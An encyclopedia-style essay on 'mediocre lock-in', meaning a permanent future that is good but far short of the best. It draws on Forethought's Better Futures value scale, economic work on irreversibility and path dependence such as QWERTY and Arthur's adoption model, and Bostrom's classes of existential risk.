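# Mediocre lock-in as a failure distinct from catastrophe

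## What a stable but mediocre future is

A mediocre lock-in is a lasting state of civilisation that is better than extinction but far worse than what people could have achieved. The idea comes from work on the very long-run future, which has mostly concerned existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill (2025) discussed at length the possibility that humanity might survive, grow rich and stay at peace, yet still achieve only a small part of the value within its reach. Philosophers disagree about whether that would be a distinct kind of failure or a pleasant form of existential catastrophe.

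Take three ways things could go. In one, humanity dies out within a few centuries and nothing of moral worth replaces it.

In another future, a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it at any time, wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms no one else. They bargain over disputes that their ancestors would have fought over. Science advances without endangering the world, nature has recovered, and animals and artificial minds suffer very little. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, who wrote two of the essays together, call this society common-sense utopia. Suppose that it also becomes permanent, so that its size, laws and ideas of a good life stay roughly the same for as long as civilisation lasts.

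This permanence rules out the remaining future. Nobody can describe that future with confidence, but by definition it is much better than common-sense utopia, perhaps because it contains vastly more flourishing lives, or lives of a quality no one has yet experienced.

The permanent common-sense utopia has no victims in the ordinary sense, which makes it hard to say what, if anything, has gone wrong there. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) takes a disaster to be something very bad and a risk to involve something undesirable, and doubts that a mere lack of positive value qualifies as either. Knutsson also doubts that positive value exists. Anyone who disagrees has to argue that missing the better future is a loss, and then say how large the loss is.

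### A scale with two fixed points

Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to measure the value of futures. They set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. To value another future F, they find the probability p at which having F for certain would be exactly as good as a lottery with a chance p of the best feasible future and a chance 1 − p of extinction. The lottery is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so F is also worth p. A future is therefore worth less than 0.5 if a 50–50 chance of the best feasible future or extinction would be better than having that future for certain.

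The construction rests on a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Economists usually apply it to one person's preferences, but here it applies to an impartial ranking of prospects as better or worse. The ranking must meet four conditions. It must compare any two prospects. If one prospect ranks above a second, and the second above a third, the first must rank above the third. No outcome may be so good or so bad that no odds could balance it. And mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportion, must leave their order unchanged. Some reasonable moral views fail at least one of these conditions, such as the view that two very different societies can be neither equally good nor one better than the other. On such a view, there may be no definite fraction of the possible value that a future achieves. Moorhouse and MacAskill mostly leave these views aside.

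The "best feasible" future is what humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of possible outcomes, which need not be perfect. The percentile is based on the probabilities that an observer far better informed than anyone alive would assign, though even that observer would not know how chaotic processes will turn out. The benchmark also has to stay fixed, because if it rose whenever humanity's prospects improved, a policy that made every possible future better would bring humanity no closer to it.

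A near-best future, or eutopia, is worth at least 0.9, and a mostly-great future at least 0.5. These thresholds are only for convenience. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth exactly as much as going from 0.45 to 0.55, although only the second change crosses a threshold.

In a summary of one of their essays, *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 10 per cent chance of a truly best-case future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction in a few hundred years. Their intuitions strongly favour the guaranteed option. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a later Forethought paper, reports a similar intuition at longer odds. If common-sense utopia is guaranteed, no possible future seems good enough to justify a 99.9 per cent risk of painless extinction instead.

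These reactions do not show that a common-sense utopia is mostly great. Someone who refuses the 10 per cent gamble values it above 0.1, and someone who refuses the 0.1 per cent gamble values it above 0.001. A person could refuse both and still value it at 0.3, well short of mostly great. An even gamble would decide the matter. Moorhouse and MacAskill also think intuition already goes wrong at 10 per cent, since a common-sense utopia could have moral flaws that its inhabitants do not see.

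If they are right, people should hope for a 60–40 gamble between eutopia and extinction over many guaranteed futures that look wonderful. (With eutopia at 0.9, that gamble is worth 0.54.) This sounds alarming, but they separate hoping for a gamble from choosing it, since one can think a gamble more valuable and still think it very wrong to take large risks on behalf of other people. Knutsson would add that imposing a risk of great harm is especially hard to justify for the sake of a pure benefit, one that relieves nothing bad. Moving from common-sense utopia to something better is close to a pure benefit.

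A future worth a tiny fraction of the best feasible one need not be barren or hollow, though Moorhouse, answering readers in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, worried that it sounds that way. The joy, freedom and discovery in it would be real, and could dwarf everything people have enjoyed so far. The fraction measures how that future compares with the best feasible one, not how it feels to live there.

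### How good a state is, and how hard it is to leave

A middling state may be what people should want for a while, if they can leave it. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) uses the term "viatopia" for a society that has not reached a near-best future but is heading for one, even if nobody yet knows what that future will look like. Life in such a society might be quite plain. MacAskill compares viatopia to the higher ground that lost travellers seek so they can survey the terrain.

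A society can be good without being stable, as a near-best liberal democracy would be if nothing stopped a later ruler from overturning it. The same society would be both good and hard to leave if it had made basic human rights impossible to repeal and could change only through voting or moral reflection. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, a study of how artificial general intelligence could stabilise institutions, suggest that this kind of stability would plausibly be good, and that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values out for ever. The permanent common-sense utopia is also hard to leave but, if Moorhouse and MacAskill are right about its value, mediocre.

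Permanence matters so much because the scale measures whole futures rather than societies at a single moment. A future in which a modest society later becomes near-best is worth close to 1, but if that society is locked in as it is, the future is worth only as much as a very long run of it.

However, common-sense utopia as described need not be permanent. Its people are free and go on learning, and MacAskill remarks that even if it lasted for thousands of years, one would not intuitively call it locked in. Something else would have to make it permanent, such as a constitution that machines enforce or an early division of the resources of space that nobody can later undo.

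Mediocre futures also differ from futures with more suffering than good, which fall below 0 on the scale because extinction would have been better. *Better Futures* largely leaves these negative futures aside. They only partly overlap with s-risks, which the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) defines as risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts. Its example of an s-risk is an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10^35 happy ones. That future would have ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one, and on many views it would be far above 0.

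Where 0 falls depends on how much happiness it takes to outweigh a given amount of suffering. Allowing for uncertainty between moral views, MacAskill tentatively estimates that bads deserve about four to ten times the weight of goods. A future with six units of happiness for each unit of suffering would be above 0 at a weight of four but below 0 at a weight of ten. People who agree on every fact about such a future could therefore still disagree about whether it is mediocre or worse than nothing.

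### Lock-in and path-dependence

Lock-in is naturally defined as a condition that nobody can escape. The philosopher Toby Ord came close to this definition in *The Precipice* (2020), writing of key aspects of the future that become "almost impossible to change". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that a definition like Ord's depends on specifying who has which options, which is often difficult, for example when someone has created beings who do not want the change.

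In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill raises a simpler objection to defining lock-in as a state that society "cannot escape". People in power may be able to change society but never do so. For example, an immortal dictator might be content with the present order, or the citizens of a common-sense utopia might vote every few years and always choose more of the same. MacAskill regards such cases as central to what "lock-in" should cover, but the "cannot escape" definition excludes them.

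Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in by what an observer could expect. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having a non-trivial probability. Extinction counts as lock-in on this definition. So would the departure of many independent groups of space colonists in different directions, if it made global coordination permanently impossible. The authors worry most about global value lock-in, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. They count such an episode even if it eventually ends, provided it lasts for millions of years and substantially affects how good the long-run future is.

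On this account, a locked-in society can still change. It might alternate between boom and bust forever. Or one country might become the dominant world power and its form of government might later change beyond recognition, but the outcome would still depend on that country, rather than its rival, having become dominant.

One acknowledged limitation of the definition is that it does not distinguish a rash decision to fix one person's current best guess from the settled view of a society that has reflected for a long time and remains open to changing its mind. *What is lock in*, a post by Formation Research, includes more of the badness in its definition of lock-in risks, which it describes as the chances that certain features of the world, usually bad parts of human culture, will stay fixed for a long time. For mediocre futures, the first definition's neutral wording seems better, because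 people disagree about whether the stable thing is bad.

"Notable" uncertainty and a "significant" reduction have no precise thresholds. MacAskill concludes that lock-in is basically a large amount of path-dependence, meaning that outcomes depend on which way things happened to go earlier. Forethought's central concept is persistent path-dependence. An effect has this property if it could easily have been otherwise, will in expectation last for a meaningful fraction of the life of civilisation, and predictably changes the expected value of the future, even very far out. All three conditions matter. For example, an arbitrary calendar might last for ever without affecting how good the future is.

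### What a separate category would require

The possibility of mediocre futures is not enough to justify giving them their own category. In 2016 the Center on Long-Term Risk made a similar argument for separating vast suffering from extinction, objecting that the standard definition of existential risk, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, grouped the two together. It argued that many value systems do not regard extinction as the worst outcome, that few people were working on astronomical suffering, and that avoiding very bad outcomes might be easier than achieving the best ones. A separate category for mediocre lock-in would need comparable support: a loss that existing categories miss, causes of its own, and some way to recognise it.

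Whether a mediocre future counts as an existential catastrophe depends largely on what counts as a "drastic" loss. If common-sense utopia is worth 0.001, making it permanent loses almost all the value the future could have had, which already meets the definition of an existential catastrophe, however happy its people are. *Beyond Existential Risk* questions why only drastic losses should count, using the example of a strong world government that would cut this century's risk of extinction from bioweapons from 1 per cent to 0 but lower the value of civilisation by 5 per cent at all later times. If V is the value of the future when humanity survives without that government, refusing it has an expected value of 0.99V and accepting it has an expected value of 0.95V. Accepting it would still be the right choice under a rule that counts only existential catastrophes.

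That loss is real, and the older category misses it, but it is too small to make the future mediocre. If V were 1, life under the world government would be worth 0.95, which is still near-best. The case for a separate category has to rest on intermediate futures, worth perhaps 0.2 or 0.4, where it is unclear whether "drastic" applies.

*Beyond Existential Risk* names several decisions that could become permanent without anyone acting maliciously: the creation of a world government, the legal rights of digital beings, and the allocation of resources in space. People could make each of them peacefully and with wide approval. A separate label for mediocre futures is useful mainly because of causes like these, since people already guard against threats such as a tyrant's seizure of power or a hostile AI. Anyone building a threat model would have to trace how such a decision leads to a lasting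 loss and identify when people could still have chosen differently.

Recognition may be the hardest of the three. People notice a famine or a coup, but the loss in a permanent common-sense utopia is visible only by comparison with a future nobody has seen, and MacAskill says we should act as if we have almost no idea what the best feasible futures look like. A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* suggested no longer aiming for a distant target. The reader compared society to a ship drifting through better and worse waters, and proposed improving the ship so that it reliably moves towards better ones. Judging those improvements would not require knowing how good the best feasible future is. But the reader granted that the ship would probably settle in a local optimum, plausibly very good in absolute terms but short of the best. If it stayed there permanently and the best was far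 better, that would be a mediocre lock-in.

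## How economists explained irreversible choices and inferior standards, 1974 to 2000

Long before anyone wrote about locking in a civilisation's values, economists studied similar problems on a smaller scale. They asked when a government should delay cutting a road through a forest, and why typists might keep using a keyboard that slowed them down. Later discussion of lock-in rests on two of their results. Delaying a choice that nobody can undo can be worthwhile, and many sensible choices can add up to a poor standard that nobody then has a reason to leave.

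### The value of waiting

Planners often weight each possible outcome of a project by its probability, add up the results, and go ahead if the total is positive. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this method leaves out part of the value of waiting when the project is irreversible. People who build on a wild valley cannot get it back, so leaving it alone for another year has an extra value if they may learn in the meantime how much the wild valley is worth. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information that a delay brings before an irreversible commitment.

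This extra value exists even without a dislike of risk. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, proved that planners who care only about expected value will still make irreversible decisions too often if they replace uncertain quantities with their averages. The paper's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

The same reasoning applies to institutions. Suppose a society must choose between institutions A and B, and can never change its mind. If one view of the good is right, A is worth 60 and B is worth 20. If a rival view is right, the values are the other way round. The odds are even, so committing to either one now is worth 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 40. Alternatively, the society can wait, at a cost of 5, and with probability q it will find out which view is right. If it does, it picks the better institution and gets 60. If it doesn't, it has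 to guess and gets 40 on average. Waiting is therefore worth

60q + 40(1 − q) − 5 = 40 + 20q − 5,

which exceeds 40 only if q is greater than 0.25. With a 50 per cent chance of learning the truth, waiting is worth 45. With a 10 per cent chance it is worth 37, and the society should commit at once.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the right rule for business investment: a firm should commit only when it would lose more by deferring than the information is expected to be worth. Here, that means comparing the loss of 5 from delay with the information's expected value of 20q. Someone who looked only at the averages would never wait, because both institutions are worth 40 and delay loses 5. If the society could switch institutions later without loss, it would not need to wait, since it could adopt A today and move to B if A turned out to be wrong.

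The example assumes that people can learn which moral view is right, and that they can learn it while doing nothing. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had similarly assumed that information about development would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. If people can discover the merits of an institution only by living under it, then q is zero for a society that waits, and the society loses 5 by waiting and gains nothing.

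The result is also less general when a commitment can vary in size rather than being all or nothing. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that uncertainty and irreversibility favour caution in more cases than economists had recognised, but not in all. For example, the effect fails if people are very unwilling to trade consumption between periods.

### How a market can settle on the worse technology

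Many standards have no planner who could decide to wait. They emerge from the choices of people thinking only about their own needs. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, built a simple model of how this happens.

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Buyers enter the market one at a time, as their old machines wear out. Each buyer takes whichever technology pays more at that moment and keeps it. Half the buyers, type R, naturally prefer A, and the other half, type S, naturally prefer B. Their payoffs also depend on nA and nB, the numbers of people who have already adopted each technology:

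| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R buyer | aR + r·nA | bR + r·nB |
| S buyer | aS + s·nA | bS + s·nB |

Given the natural preferences, aR is greater than bR and bS is greater than aS. If r and s are positive, the technologies have increasing returns, meaning that each becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Supersonic aircraft, for instance, improved rapidly once designers had experience of them in flight.

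An S buyer will give up B for A once aS + s·nA > bS + s·nB, or equivalently once

nA − nB > (bS − aS)/s.

From then on both types choose A. Every purchase widens A's lead, so no later S buyer has a reason to choose B. R buyers likewise switch to B permanently once B's lead exceeds (aR − bR)/r. Until A's lead reaches one of these two limits, it rises by one when an R buyer arrives and falls by one when an S buyer arrives. Because the order of arrival is random, the lead behaves like the winnings of a gambler betting on coin tosses, and it is certain to reach one of the limits eventually.

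Suppose each earlier adoption of a standard adds 2 to its payoff, R buyers prefer A by 5, and S buyers prefer B by 13. S buyers switch to A when it is 7 adoptions ahead, and R buyers switch to B when it is 3 ahead. The chance that A gets 7 ahead before B gets 3 ahead is 3/(3 + 7), or 0.3. B is the better standard for the buyers as a group, because S buyers gain more from it than R buyers lose. B usually wins, but three times in ten A takes the whole market because enough R buyers happened to come early.

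An observer who knew everyone's preferences, but not the order of arrival, could not have predicted which technology would win. A small tax or subsidy could not undo the result afterwards either, because the gap in payoffs keeps growing. Under diminishing returns, by contrast, a technology loses some of its appeal as it pulls ahead. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as engineers use up the best dam sites. In Arthur's model, the market then splits evenly between the two technologies, whatever the early accidents.

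Each buyer in the model knows every version on sale and picks the one that is best for them. The worse standard survives without malice or carelessness because, once it is far enough ahead, keeping it is everyone's best choice.

Arthur's better-known article of 1989 includes a table of payoffs in which the worse technology wins without any luck. All buyers are alike. Technology A gives its first adopter a payoff of 10, and the payoff rises by 1 with every ten adoptions. B's payoff starts at only 4 but rises by 3 with every ten. After thirty adoptions either payoff would be 13, and after a hundred B's would be 34 and A's only 20. But the first buyer compares 10 with 4 and chooses A. Each later buyer finds A slightly better still, so B never gets the early adopters it would need to improve.

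The same figures show how quickly a mistake becomes expensive to correct, assuming that payoffs rise evenly between the values in the table. At the outset, a government that wanted B to win would have to top up the payoffs of B's first twenty adopters to match the 10 that A offered, at a total cost of 63. If it waited until a hundred people had adopted A, it would have to match a payoff of 20, which would take 54 subsidised adopters and cost about 435.

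Arthur therefore advised governments with a clear favourite to steer adoption toward it early. But they often have no clear favourite, because the eventual returns to an undeveloped technology are hard to know. Exploring many such technologies is also costly.

### The dispute over the keyboard

The typewriter became the standard example of lock-in. Early machines had various keyboard layouts, most often alphabetical. In 1873 Christopher Sholes, whose typing bars kept jamming, rearranged the letters so that the bars for most words would come up from different directions. The top row began with QWERTY. Typists learned this layout, employers bought machines to suit the typists, and rival manufacturers copied the layout. August Dvorak's layout of the 1930s, which its supporters considered much faster, won few users.

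David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, explained QWERTY's dominance by three features of the typewriter business. Machines and typists' skills were useful only in combination, the costs of using a layout fell as more people used it, and typists could not easily unlearn what they had learned. David accepted a report that retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard would pay for itself within about ten days, and concluded that competition had driven the industry into "standardization on the wrong system".

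In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was the wrong standard. Most claims for the rival Dvorak layout could be traced to Dvorak himself, who held the patent and had been involved in a favourable wartime study by the US Navy. A later government study found no clear advantage for his keyboard, and ergonomics research found little difference between the two. If that is right, QWERTY shows how an accidental standard can last, but it isn't an example of lock-in to an inferior one.

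Liebowitz and Margolis had a more general objection to the word "inferior". In their 1995 paper *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they separated three claims that writers on the subject often ran together, using the rivalry between the videotape formats VHS and Beta as an example. If the formats were equally good and VHS won by chance, the past mattered but did no harm. If Beta turned out to be better in a way that nobody could have foreseen, people might regret the choice, but it was reasonable when they made it. The market failed only if there was a feasible way to get Beta and someone knew, or could have found out, that it was better. They called this last case "third-degree" path dependence and thought it rare.

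In their account, the actual contest between the formats was not a failure of this kind, because buyers preferred VHS and chose it despite Beta's early lead. Sony launched Betamax in 1975 with one-hour tapes and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS used a larger cassette, which could hold more tape. When RCA began selling four-hour VHS machines in 1977, they overtook Beta within months.

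Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that Arthur's table leaves out the ways people escape such traps. They reasoned that if an adopter's payoff depends on how many others eventually join, and everyone expects more than thirty to do so, everyone can see that B will be better and choose it from the start. This does not necessarily follow, because a buyer who expected everyone else to choose A would do best to choose A as well. Arthur had already noted that expectations with very little basis can become self-fulfilling.

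Their point about ownership is more persuasive. Arthur had assumed that nobody owned either technology. Over a hundred adoptions in the table, buyers gain a total of about 1,900 from B and about 1,500 from A, so an owner of B could afford to pay the first adopters to choose it and recover the money from later ones. A's owner could also bid for the first adopters, but would have less to gain.

Experiments have given the sceptics some support. The economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran laboratory markets in 2009 and found none that stayed with an inferior product, according to *Battle of the Keys* (2021), an account of the dispute on the blog Jane Takes On History. But laboratory sessions are short, and participants have no careers or machinery invested in the standard they began with. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, David defended the wider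 idea of path dependence as a property of processes that never escape the influence of their own history, whether or not the result is inefficient.

The distinction between regret and avoidable error matters for mediocre futures too. Suppose a society locks in its institutions in good faith and only later discovers a much better alternative. By Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, nobody acted inefficiently, but on the scale that Moorhouse and MacAskill use, the loss is as large as if someone had known. How much people know when they choose also depends partly on when they choose, as the work of Arrow, Fisher and Henry makes clear. If a delay would have done little harm and would probably have settled the question, a society that commits today has made an avoidable mistake, even if it picked the best option on today's evidence.

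### Learning too late

Waiting helps little if people learn about a technology mainly by using it. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described the resulting "dilemma of control". He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. Part of the reason is political, since people and institutions adjust to a technology as it spreads, and some acquire an interest in keeping it (*Social Control of Technological Risks*).

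The example of the two institutions illustrates this dilemma. Suppose a society adopts A, has a probability q of learning from experience which view of the good is right, and can then move to B at a cost of c. Leaving aside any harm done during the trial, this plan is worth 40 + q(20 − c/2). The society gets the full benefit of what it learns if switching is free, but no benefit if switching costs 40, because that cancels the gain from moving from an institution worth 20 to one worth 60. Collingridge worried that q and c rise together, because the experience that exposes a mistake also entrenches it.

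Better forecasting would ease the dilemma, but Collingridge did not expect it to be good enough. He recommends decisions that people can recognize as mistakes and easily reverse, and he examines what makes mature technologies inflexible, including long lead times, large scale and competition. The society in the example would therefore keep c low while it learns, perhaps by trying A in one region first. Such a trial can be worth more than either waiting or committing. With q at 0.5 and c at 10, the trial is worth 47.5, while waiting is worth 45 even if the society would learn just as much by waiting.

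### Why institutions are harder to replace than products

Institutions have much in common with the technologies in Arthur's model. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, compared an organisation's communication codes and channels to durable machinery, since both are costly to build and hard to repurpose. Institutions also coordinate people by giving them matching expectations, and their parts depend on one another, so changing one rule may mean changing several.

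In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), Pierson argued that politics is especially prone to increasing returns. The Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson's Path Dependence)* (2008), which applies the argument to the US Congress, quotes four reasons from Pierson's later book. Political action is mostly collective, so the value of joining a party or movement depends on how many others join. Politics has many institutions, and many of them bind people who never agreed to them. People in power can use their authority to gain more, for example by changing the rules for the next election. Politics is also complex and opaque, so it is hard to tell whether a policy has failed or who is to blame.

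People also adapt to the institutions they have. The economist Douglass North, whom Pierson cites, observed that if a society's rules reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates. They could then lose that investment if the rules improve.

The remedies that Liebowitz and Margolis found in markets are weaker in politics. An investor can buy a promising technology and subsidise its first users, but nobody can buy a better constitution and collect part of the benefit from future citizens. Citizens also can't switch laws as easily as customers switch products. They usually have to persuade millions of others or leave the country. Pierson adds that politicians have short time horizons, and that the designers of political institutions often deliberately make them hard to change, to bind their successors. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, conceded that outside markets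 "less is known". Their case against the typewriter story is therefore weak evidence that societies will escape from inferior laws.

Standards that are hard to change can still be replaced. Lock-in lasts forever in Arthur's model because buyers never choose twice, no third technology appears, and nobody organises a joint switch. Those assumptions don't hold for real standards. VHS beat Beta, but the DVD later replaced it. In 1967 Sweden moved all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right, a change that no driver could safely have made alone. Liebowitz and Margolis remark that, unlike extinct turtles, which will not come back when shells become useful again, people who regret a social choice can often return to their old ways.

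QWERTY has lasted for about 150 years, which is very short compared with how long civilisation could last. Increasing returns can explain why a mediocre arrangement survives for generations even when everyone acts reasonably. For it to survive as long as civilisation does, something would also have to prevent the new inventions, outside competitors and organised reforms that have ended such arrangements in the past. Researchers asked in detail whether advanced technology could do that only later.

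## How mediocre futures were classed with catastrophe, and the first objections, 2002 to 2024

Philosophers first treated a permanently mediocre future as a kind of disaster. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) listed extinction as only one of the ways humanity could suffer an irreversible loss. Most later writers kept this broad category but disagreed about how large a loss must be to count as a catastrophe, and about what to measure it against.

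### Surviving with little of value

Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and how severely. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable, because people can recover from it or cope. A terminal harm either kills its victims or permanently cripples them, radically reducing their potential to live the kind of life they want. A life sentence in prison, for example, is terminal for the prisoner. An existential risk is a risk of terminal harm to humanity as a whole. Such harm would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

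Whether a bad regime counts as an existential risk depends largely on how long it lasts. Bostrom writes that a Nazi-style empire that ruled for a decade would be extremely horrible but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover, whereas one that nobody could ever get rid of would be terminal.

Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes. In a bang, humanity suddenly goes extinct. In a crunch, human life goes on but never reaches posthumanity, in which people or their successors have far greater capacities than anyone has now. In a shriek, they reach posthumanity but achieve only "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable". In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value, or keeps them only to a tiny degree.

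Only bangs require anyone to die early, and none of the other classes requires misery. Bostrom's example of a crunch is Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose rulers keep nearly everyone content. In one of his shrieks, a stable world government with mistaken religious or ethical convictions chooses to realise only a very small part of the good that a posthuman world could contain.

Bostrom's definition of a shriek depends on what is desirable, so people with different values will count different futures as shrieks, a problem he left unresolved. For example, many people want very much not to die. If a desirable posthuman world has to include most of the people alive today, then even a smooth transition to a flourishing world eighty years from now would be an existential disaster, because nearly all of them would be dead by then.

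He did not count it as a whimper if a civilisation ran out of usable energy in the very distant future, having realised "a good part of its potential". He put the total probability of existential disaster at at least 25 per cent. He thought crunches were much less likely than bangs, but that shrieks had a substantial probability.

The same paper introduced Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He described it as a kind of satisficing rule, one that looks for a good enough result instead of the best, and did not claim that it was always right. He proposed it because he feared that people who wanted to help humanity would spread their efforts over projects that felt good and achieved little. But Maxipok gives no reason to prefer one okay outcome to another, because it only sorts outcomes into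 okay and not okay.

### The comparison between safety and speed

Bostrom made his main argument for putting existential risk first a year later. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) estimates how many lives humanity forgoes by not yet having settled the stars around it. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars. If each star can power 10^42 computer operations a second, and running a human mind takes 10^17, the supercluster could support about 10^38 minds at once. Humanity therefore forgoes about 10^38 lives for each century of delay, or roughly 10^29 a second. If there were no simulated minds and only ten billion biological people lived around each star, it would still forgo more than 10^13 lives a second.

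Bostrom argued that reducing extinction risk matters more than avoiding delay, even though these figures seem to favour haste. Suppose that a settled supercluster would last T years and be equally valuable in each of them. A delay of d years loses a fraction d/T of the total value, and an extra percentage point of extinction risk loses 0.01 of it in expectation, so the two losses are equal when d = 0.01T. Galaxies last for billions of years, and even if T is only one billion, removing one percentage point of risk is worth a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom concluded that for a utilitarian who wants as much total well-being as possible, "Maximize expected aggregate utility!" can be simplified to "Minimize existential risk!"

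This calculation compares safety with speed and leaves out quality. Bostrom assumed that the lives would be worth living, which he called a weak assumption. It is enough to show that failing to settle the stars would be a great loss, but not that all settled futures are about equally good. Suppose that each year is worth q, where 1 is the value of a year in the best feasible future. A future of T years is then worth qT, and permanently raising q from 0.50 to 0.51 is worth as much as avoiding a delay of 20 million years. Under Bostrom's definition, a large permanent shortfall in quality would count as an existential catastrophe, but an improvement of this size would not count as preventing one.

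### Decline without a disaster

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) described how ordinary competition could produce a whimper. Its example begins with uploads, minds copied from brains into computers. An upload can copy itself almost immediately, so a population of uploads could double within days, and no economy could keep pace. Human incomes have risen over the past two centuries because reproduction is slow and most people do not want as many children as possible. Without those restraints, average income would fall close to the cost of staying alive.

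Under that pressure, small differences in efficiency determine which uploads survive. Some uploads hire specialised modules to do their arithmetic, express their thoughts and finally make their decisions, and they outcompete the uploads that prefer to do these things themselves. The economy might eventually consist entirely of modules that feel nothing. Bostrom writes that it would be rich and technically brilliant, but "there would be nobody there to benefit from it".

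In a milder version, the workers remain conscious but have no time for humour, love, games, art or friendship, because those who spend every hour on repetitive work outcompete the rest. Bostrom doubts that play and display would survive among uploads as they have in nature, where they advertise qualities that are hard to fake, as the peacock's tail does. Much of that display helps animals attract mates, but uploads would reproduce by copying. Auditors could also check a stranger's qualities more efficiently, just as lenders today look at bank statements and ignore expensive watches. And hard-to-fake displays need not be worth having, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying their wealth.

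The losers of such a competition can survive. Suppose hobbyists, who spend some of their resources on enjoying life, start with the same total wealth as their single-minded rivals. The hobbyists' wealth grows by 1 per cent a year and the rivals' by 2 per cent. After 700 years the hobbyists are about a thousand times richer than when they began, but they own only about a thousandth of everything. In 2002 Bostrom thought such an outcome might be a whimper, depending on how much potential humanity lost. By 2004 he called it a disaster even if the hobbyists survived in the same numbers, because their rivals would use up matter and energy that could have served better purposes. He allowed that unfeeling machines could be a benefit overall if they enlarged the total enough.

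No single country could stop the process by subsidising its hobbyists, because less scrupulous countries would overtake it. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could, meaning a world order with one independent decision-making power at the top, such as a democratic world government or a stable alliance. It could tax the outsourcing of mental functions and use the money to support richer forms of life. But a singleton could also hold humanity in a poor state, and Bostrom later warned that strong global coordination without safeguards would create serious existential risks of its own. He claimed only that past progress gives little reason to trust that evolution won't go this way, not that it will.

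### How large a loss is drastic?

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) restated Maxipok almost unchanged but reorganised the classes around technological maturity. A civilisation is technologically mature when its productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. The four classes are human extinction, in which humanity dies out before reaching maturity; permanent stagnation, in which it survives but never reaches maturity; flawed realisation, in which it reaches maturity in a badly defective way; and subsequent ruination, in which it reaches maturity with good prospects but later ruins them.

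Permanent stagnation has three forms. Civilisation might collapse and never recover, cycle endlessly between collapse and recovery, or stop progressing somewhat above today's level, which Bostrom calls plateauing. He argued that cycles and plateaus become less likely the longer they would have to last, because some disruption would eventually push humanity up to maturity or down towards extinction. A plateau would need something to hold it in place, such as a global regime that used ubiquitous surveillance and altered people's brain chemistry.

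Bostrom describes a flawed realisation as "dismally and irremediably flawed". "Irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly fix the flaw later, and "dismally" means that humanity realises only a small part of the value it could otherwise have had. Sometimes the value comes early and then fades, for instance because humanity splits into factions that can never reunite, or because colonists burn up the resources of space in a race to claim them. In other cases humanity never puts its mature technology to good use. Unconscious machines might replace people, or vast numbers of minds might be far less happy than they could have been. Bostrom's last example is the nearest to a permanent common-sense utopia. The minds are numerous and very happy, but some other crucial ingredient of the best futures is missing.

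Bostrom imagined a fully reliable genie that offered humanity any future it wanted. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might pick a dismally flawed future that looked best at the time. For similar reasons, he did not recommend settling into any state merely because it could last. He compared humanity to a rocket in mid-air, which could hover longer by burning less fuel but would do better to keep up enough thrust to escape Earth's gravity.

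Stagnation has a purely factual definition, while flawed realisation depends on a value judgement. A contented society that stays for ever just short of technological maturity therefore counts as permanent stagnation even if it achieves 60 per cent of the best feasible value, a loss few people would call drastic. The same society would not count as stagnant if its technology were slightly better, enough to reach maturity.

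Bostrom's scheme also leaves unclear how to classify futures in the middle of the range. It treats a future that realises a small part of the possible value as dismal, and one that realises "a reasonably large part" before the universe runs down as an existential success. He gave no figures for either, so a future that realises 30% of the possible value could plausibly go in either group or neither.

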